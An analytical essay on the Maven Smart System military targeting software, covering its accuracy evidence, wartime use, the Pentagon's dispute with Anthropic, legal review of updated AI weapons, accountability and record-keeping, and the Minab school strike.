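The Maven Smart System is the best case for judging whether evidence has kept pace with use. It grew out of Project Maven, which began with object detection in drone video. As CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains, the system combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other data on one map. Vision models put a yellow box around each possible target. A person can then check the label, compare the aircraft or weapons available nearby, order a strike and watch the result without changing programs. In exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

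The most recent public figures on accuracy date from 2024, when Maven identified 60 per cent of objects correctly in the corps' evaluations and human analysts identified 84 per cent. The figures do not separate objects that Maven missed from those it mislabelled, although the two errors have very different consequences. They also apply only to the conditions of those trials. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project, models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 per cent of the time against the jungle of the Philippines. The algorithms also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with tanks that had lost their turrets.

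A force can benefit from software that is less accurate than its analysts, provided that people check its work properly. Out of 1,000 objects, Maven at its 2024 accuracy would get 400 wrong and analysts would get 160 wrong. If people reviewed every label and never overturned a correct one, they would have to fix 240 of Maven's 400 errors, or 60 per cent, to match analysts working alone. Tired or hurried reviewers might not manage that. But the comparison understates Maven's value, because analysts working alone would never have looked at most of the footage.

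American forces used Maven on a far larger scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including a school. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that Maven helped them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and that its users grew from 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September. In March the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent programme.

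Language models have further raised the number of targets Maven could process, from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, according to Manson's finding reported by GZERO Media (2026). A team of twenty, as in the Army exercise, would have less than six minutes of one person's time for each of 5,000 daily targets, even working around the clock. A wartime command has more people than that, but Manson also thinks that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that humans always made the final decision. This is compatible with Manson's concern, since a person can make the final decision without having time to check the information behind it.

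Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir, which builds the system, appears to have published a newer accuracy figure. Both declined to comment on its performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). At the September conference that Harper covered, officials gave numbers of users and targets but no error rate. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically since 2024 "by all accounts", but gives no measurement. This is quite likely, since vision models have improved a lot in two years, but the size of the improvement is unknown outside the programme. The 2024 test is also weak evidence of how well the language models perform, since they do a different job.

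In *Maven's dawn*, the journalist Shabibi (2026) tried to judge the system by its results instead, and found that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so this comparison cannot show that the software caused the rise, but it is evidence against the claim that AI was already making strikes more precise.

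Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria, which a commander ordered on a vehicle that Maven had detected and people had missed. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly recognised a vehicle, so better object identification would not have helped. An evaluation of a targeting system also has to measure how often the people it points to are lawful targets.

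### Who controls a supplier's updates

Until 2026, Maven's language tools depended on a single model, Anthropic's Claude, which was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. An under secretary later admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". This dependence became awkward when a dispute arose over the terms of use.

Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the court's opinion, gives the dates. Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February, two days before the war began. On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief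 information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days. At the time, Central Command was using Claude through Maven to generate and rank targets. The Pentagon was thus relying in combat on a model it had just declared a supply chain risk, presumably because it had no replacement ready.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had used two different laws. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, ruling that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority saw a risk in both the department and its contractors using Claude.

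CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a comment from a technology industry association, criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. The ruling may not last, as Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

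The June memorandum is intended to limit suppliers' power through contracts. It bars suppliers from disabling or materially changing a system without approval, and directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Exceptions can last up to a year and may cover arrangements for testing.

These terms protect commanders from suddenly losing their software or having it changed, but the power to approve an update is of limited use if officials cannot find out what it changes. Suppose a supplier offers a model that summarises intelligence reports more clearly but more often omits a warning that a building has changed its use. The supplier's benchmarks would show an improvement, and an official with 30 days and no independent test cases would probably approve the update. The record would then suggest that the government had been in control, although the official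 had not known about the omissions.

Changing suppliers is a very large update. By 1 May the Pentagon had authorised eight AI companies for its most secret networks, which reduces its dependence on any one of them but increases the number of models that need testing. If each company released a new model every three months, testers would face 32 a year, or one about every 11 days, and they could learn little about one company's model from testing another's.

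### What Congress ordered

Congress has tried to fill some of these gaps. The fiscal year 2026 defence act provided for three bodies to test or oversee AI, and separate provisions dealt with the test office.

| What Congress provided for | Purpose | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| A testing sandbox | A protected environment in which to try out AI | Not established by August 2026, deadline passed |
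| A cross-functional evaluation team | Assessing AI models | Not established by August 2026, deadline passed |
| A governance subcommittee | Deciding who is accountable for overseeing AI | Not established by August 2026, deadline passed |
| A report on the DOT&E cuts | Explaining their effect on testing | Not submitted by May 2026, deadline passed |
| An adequate budget request for DOT&E | Letting the office carry out its legal duties | Not being met, according to members of Congress in August 2026 |

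Kane and Chaudhry give the status of the three bodies, and Military Times gives that of the report. The act also directed the department to set up an AI institute at a university, but for research and training, so it would not be a permanent tester. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier programmes, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data instead of a contractor's.

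Some useful testing could already be done within 30 days. A trial on 1,000 independent labelled images measures a vision model's accuracy to within about three percentage points, and a computer can run it in minutes. Choosing fresh images and having analysts label the same set would take longer, but a prepared team could probably do it in a few weeks and reuse the human results for later versions. The Pentagon could therefore find out whether each new Maven model is still less accurate than its analysts, and tell Congress in secret if publishing the answer would help an enemy. Language models that rank targets or summarise intelligence are harder to test, because experts may disagree about the right answer. The evaluation team that Congress provided for would do most of its work on these models.

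## Who is answerable when an updated system causes harm?

A state is answerable for unlawful harm that its armed forces cause, whoever wrote or approved the update. Holding a person or company answerable is harder, because liability usually depends on what they knew, and knowledge of any one update is divided among several offices. An inquiry can rarely establish who knew what without good records.

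### The duty to review a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This legal review is separate from the decision to release an update. A weapon can work as its makers intended and still fail the review, for example because nobody can direct it at a specific military target.

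Article 36 binds only the parties to the protocol, which include Britain, Ukraine and Russia. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, although its own policy requires legal reviews of new systems, according to Callahan's *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* (2025). Callahan, who works for the AI supplier Scale AI, wants test results to be the main evidence in these reviews. His employer would benefit from more testing, but the argument is sound, because a lawyer cannot tell from a module's parameters whether it can distinguish a military truck from a farm lorry.

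States that have not joined the protocol may still have a more limited duty under customary law, which binds all states. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, an Asser Institute paper, Kwik (2025) finds growing agreement that every state must at least ensure it can use its weapons lawfully. However, few states carry out reviews, and fewer publish anything about them. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only advises people, such as the Maven targeting system, counts as a means of warfare.

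### When retraining makes a weapon new

Article 36 requires a legal review of new weapons, which suits a rifle because it changes little after an army adopts it. It is harder to decide which version of a model is a new weapon when developers retrain it every two weeks. On the strictest view, the review of a system that keeps learning becomes invalid as soon as the system enters use. Kwik considers this overstated, because changing individual parameters does not fundamentally alter what a model does. That is true of changes to a few parameters, but retraining can change all of them.

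National rules vary on which changes require a review. Kwik reports that Australia reviews "adaptations and modifications of existing weapons", and Britain reviews any change in a system's use or capability. Another common test is whether an upgrade changes combat performance. Suppose developers retrain the vehicle module to find tanks under a new kind of net. The Australian wording appears to cover this, since retraining modifies the module. Under the British wording, somebody has to decide whether finding the same tanks under a different net is a new capability. The performance test would cover almost every update, because developers retrain a model to change its performance.

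All these rules apply only when the system changes. Kwik's main contribution is to point out that people's knowledge of a system can change while the system stays the same. Suppose the module has always mistaken one kind of ambulance for a military truck, and crews discover this a year after its approval. A rule about modifications does not apply, even though the lawyer approved the module without knowing about the error. Belgium comes closest to closing this gap by requiring another evaluation when relevant new information emerges after a review.

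A workable rule would combine the two approaches. A lawyer would review the module again if an update changed something the first opinion relied on, such as the target types, the surroundings, the human confirmation or how often the module wrongly marks civilian vehicles. The lawyer would also review it again if anyone learned that an assumption about one of these had been false from the start.

### Iterative Assessment, step by step

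Kwik proposes Iterative Assessment, a cycle of legal review, monitoring and correction that continues for as long as a force uses a system. Kwik explains it with an invented case in which autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation. A pattern on traditional local clothing, seen from one angle, makes the software misclassify the wearer. The testers had included local clothing in their trials but had not tested that angle. Several platoons each see one such death and assume it is an isolated accident.

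The cycle starts with an ordinary legal review, except that the lawyer treats the result as provisional. Approval means the lawyer reasonably believes the drone is lawful on the evidence so far. It can include conditions, such as a ban on using the drone in certain regions.

Once the drone is in use, the force checks whether it harmed civilians as well as whether it hit its targets. Armed forces already assess their strikes, but Kwik cites research showing that American assessments mostly concern military success. Each platoon then reports errors to neighbouring platoons and to its superiors. Commanders who see several reports together can recognise patterns that a single platoon could not.

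Commanders then have to act before anyone knows the exact cause of the error. One might ground the drone, another might fly it only where reconnaissance has found no local civilians, and a third might keep it for defence against attacks in empty terrain. Kwik would accept any of these decisions, but not a decision to keep flying after checking only that nobody nearby wore the distinctive clothing. At this stage, it is only a guess that the clothing causes the error. The reports show only that the error is connected to the local population, so the precaution has to cover everyone in it.

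Finally, the reports go back to the legal reviewer, who can add restrictions or withdraw the approval with immediate effect. Kwik admits that this step would probably take longer than the month in which the deaths occurred, so commanders need to act first.

Most of the cycle is a recommendation. Kwik acknowledges that a duty to review weapons after adoption is difficult to derive from the wording of Article 36. The commanders' part has a firmer legal basis, since the protocol requires constant care to spare civilians. Once a commander knows of the pattern, ignoring it would be hard to defend.

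### Would constant review become a formality?

A legal reviewer may begin to approve versions without reading the evidence, just as a release official with 520 versions a year might. This would be harmful, because everyone else would take the signature to mean that somebody had checked. Kwik discusses the burden of constant review and suggests that manufacturers build monitoring into their products to reduce it, but does not address the risk that reviewers stop reading the evidence.

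The best reply is that Iterative Assessment does not require a full review of every version. New evidence, rather than a fixed schedule, can trigger a review. Testers would refer a version to the lawyer only if it marked more civilian vehicles than the originally approved version, or if crews had reported a pattern of errors. If one version in twenty met either condition, the lawyer would see 26 cases a year, each with a specific problem to consider.

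The force can also check that the reviews still have some effect. An inspector could occasionally submit a file for an invented version with a serious fault and see whether the reviewer stops it. The share of reviews that end in a restriction is another check. If a reviewer has received 100 problem cases and restricted none of them, the review has probably become a formality.

This reply holds only if errors reach the reviewer. Crews have little reason to report false marks, so the force would also need people to check a random sample of footage.

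### State, commander, operator, approver and supplier

The state has the broadest responsibility. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, it is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations, even if no particular soldier is proved guilty of a crime. A civilian death is not in itself a violation, because the law allows for honest mistakes by people who did everything feasible to verify the target. The argument is therefore usually about what was feasible. It is less settled whether a court may combine what different offices of the same state knew.

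A commander decides whether to use the module in a given place and must take feasible precautions. Commanders can also be criminally responsible if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent them. The operator answers for confirming the mark. An operator who honestly believes that a lorry is military will rarely have committed a war crime, but one who confirms marks without looking may have.

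The person who approves an update usually has no direct part in the attack, so the more likely consequence is military discipline for neglecting a duty. This requires the force to have defined the duty. Suppliers mostly answer under contracts and civil law. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Boyle v. United Technologies* generally protects a military supplier if its product met precise specifications that the government had approved and it warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

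Kwik notes that prosecutors cannot establish criminal intent if a decision maker did not know of a risk, even if somebody could have discovered it. Under individual liability, a commander who collects no reports of civilian harm may therefore be safer from prosecution than one who collects them and reacts too slowly. Making the collection of reports a separate duty would reduce this advantage, because failing to collect them would then be a military disciplinary offence.

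### Released on Monday, fatal on Wednesday

Suppose the vehicle module's maker releases version nine on a Monday. On Wednesday the module marks a closed farm lorry, which version eight would have ignored, as a military truck. The operator confirms the mark, and the drone kills the driver.

The maker's test engineer had seen the fault the previous Friday. Version nine marked one in five closed farm lorries seen from behind, up from one in fifty in version eight. But the release form required only overall accuracy, which had risen from 90 to 92 per cent, so the engineer wrote "92". An officer at the release authority saw an improvement and approved the version.

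Each of the force's 20 brigades came across about five such lorries a day. On Monday and Tuesday, a typical brigade therefore saw two false marks of this kind, and its operators rejected them. Nobody added up the false marks across the force, which came to about 40, compared with about 4 in two days under version eight.

| Person | What they knew by Wednesday | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
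| The maker's test engineer | The exact fault | Told the release authority, although the form did not ask |
| The approving officer | Overall accuracy had risen | Asked which images the new version got wrong |
| The author of the form | Retraining can cause regressions | Added a space for them |
| The brigade commander | At most, two odd marks | Passed them on and asked other brigades |
| The operator | A lorry, marked as military, with seconds to decide | Made a second pass |

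The operator is the easiest person to blame because they pressed the button, but they knew almost nothing about the update. The engineer knew the most about it and was furthest from the attack. In an American court, the maker might lose its protection under the *Boyle* ruling because the engineer said nothing. Whoever wrote the form probably did most to make the accident possible, but an investigator who looked only at the attack would not identify them.

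Nobody in this account intended to kill a civilian or knowingly accepted the risk, so a criminal conviction is unlikely. The driver's family would have a better claim against the state, whose offices together had everything they needed to prevent the attack. The answer would change if the information had reached more people. If the approving officer had seen the engineer's comparison and released the version without a warning, that decision would be hard to justify. If 40 reports had reached the brigade commander on Tuesday night, continuing to attack lorries on the module's advice would have been unreasonable.

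A force can assign responsibility before an accident by naming the person who must read and sign the list of new errors. That person could no longer adequately defend themselves by saying they had not been told about those errors, although signing the list would not make the module more accurate.

### What an investigator would need

To establish these facts, an investigator would need at least six kinds of record.

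| Record | What it would settle | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Whether the drone carried version eight or nine | A technician loads the file by hand and writes nothing down |
| Training data | Whether mislabelled lorries caused the error | Developers delete or relabel the footage |
| Test results for each image | Whether anyone could have seen the fault | The maker keeps only the overall score |
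| Approval | Who accepted the risk, and on what evidence | A standing approval leaves no signature for each version |
| Thresholds | How confident the module had to be before it marked a vehicle | A unit changes the setting in the field |
| Operator actions | What the operator saw, for how long, and what they pressed | The control station overwrites its recordings |

Thresholds are easy to overlook. A vision model typically gives each possible target a score between 0 and 1, and the module marks those that score above the threshold. If a unit lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 to find more trucks, it will also get more false marks from the same version of the model. An investigator who had only the version number would test the model at 0.8 and might find nothing wrong.

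Records disappear quickly when a system is updated often. If a new version is released every fortnight, an eight-month inquiry will end about 17 versions after the one it is investigating. If the maker keeps only its three latest versions, the one that was flying when the harm occurred will be gone within six weeks. Retraining on the same data will not reproduce it, because training is partly random. Yet keeping the models takes little storage. At one byte per parameter, a model with 200 million parameters takes up 200 megabytes, and all 520 versions from a year about 104 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The training footage needs far more space.

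An attack drone also destroys any records it carries, so the force has to make its records on the ground. It has to log the model file and settings before take-off and save the incoming video and the operator's commands. But if jamming cuts the video after the operator has marked a target, nobody can later see what the software followed in the last few hundred metres of the flight.

Kwik proposes that AI systems log every input and output, and cites the Aegis combat system on American warships as a precedent. In 1988, after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, Aegis recordings showed that the aircraft had been climbing, although crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship. But a small attack drone, unlike a ship, does not survive to be examined, so any logs stored only on board would be lost.

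Organisations also have to label their records consistently. A maker may identify a model by its build date, a brigade by a nickname and the ministry by a contract number. Kreps, who described the four routes by which AI enters military use, has proposed uniform metadata, with everyone describing their systems and records in the same fields. For the module, these could include the version, the camera, the threshold, the approval and its expiry date. An investigator, or a commander who wanted to ground version nine, could then find every flight that used it within minutes. The proposal would work less well for a model that a volunteer has sent to a unit over a chat group, because the volunteer and the unit might not fill in the fields. Standard fields also don't help if nobody recorded the test results.

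### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, while Iranian state media put the toll at 168.

The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), relayed an American news report on what Pentagon investigators had found about the US strike on an Iranian primary school. American records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the change and recorded it, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The correction therefore existed for about seven years without reaching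 the people who chose the targets.

Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed humans. By September, investigators had reportedly listed excessive reliance on AI among the causes, along with faulty intelligence and old images. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target and that some US Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much.

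These accounts are compatible. On the public evidence, the software passed on a wrong record rather than mistaking a school for a barracks in a photograph. It did so much faster than people could have, and some people took its recommendation as a sign that somebody had checked. Better object recognition would not have corrected the record.

It is less clear who should have noticed that the record was old. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which builds Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Yet The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".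 Either some staff did not know about the alerts or the sources disagree. Bloomberg also reported that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts.

The check was probably feasible. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a stored record with a recent image, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which about 63 analysts could do in one eight-hour day. The United States chose when to begin the war, so analysts could have done much of this work in advance.

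The UN mission, which reported on 17 September, has made the fullest findings of any official body. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026). AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

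The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and found recklessness, as quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). If failing to check can amount to recklessness, ignorance protects decision makers much less than Kwik's account suggests. But Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes the mission's reasoning, and Rona writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The mission also worked without American help because US officials did not answer its requests.

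The Pentagon's own findings were still unpublished on 23 October, almost eight months after the strike. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that investigators had submitted them to Central Command in April, but that by July leaders had not ordered the usual review of the intelligence behind the strike. An official said the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections, so politics may explain part of the delay.

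AP (2026) reconstructed much of the strike without the Pentagon's help, because the school was a fixed site that satellites had photographed for years and witnesses had filmed the aftermath. But outside evidence cannot show who saw an alert, who dismissed it or which version of the software ranked the target. Investigators would have even less evidence after a strike on a farm lorry on a country road.

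Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compares old records with new images could well have detected the change at Minab. It would need to be tested for how many changed sites it misses, and someone would have to be responsible for acting on its alerts, since officials reportedly ignored earlier alerts.
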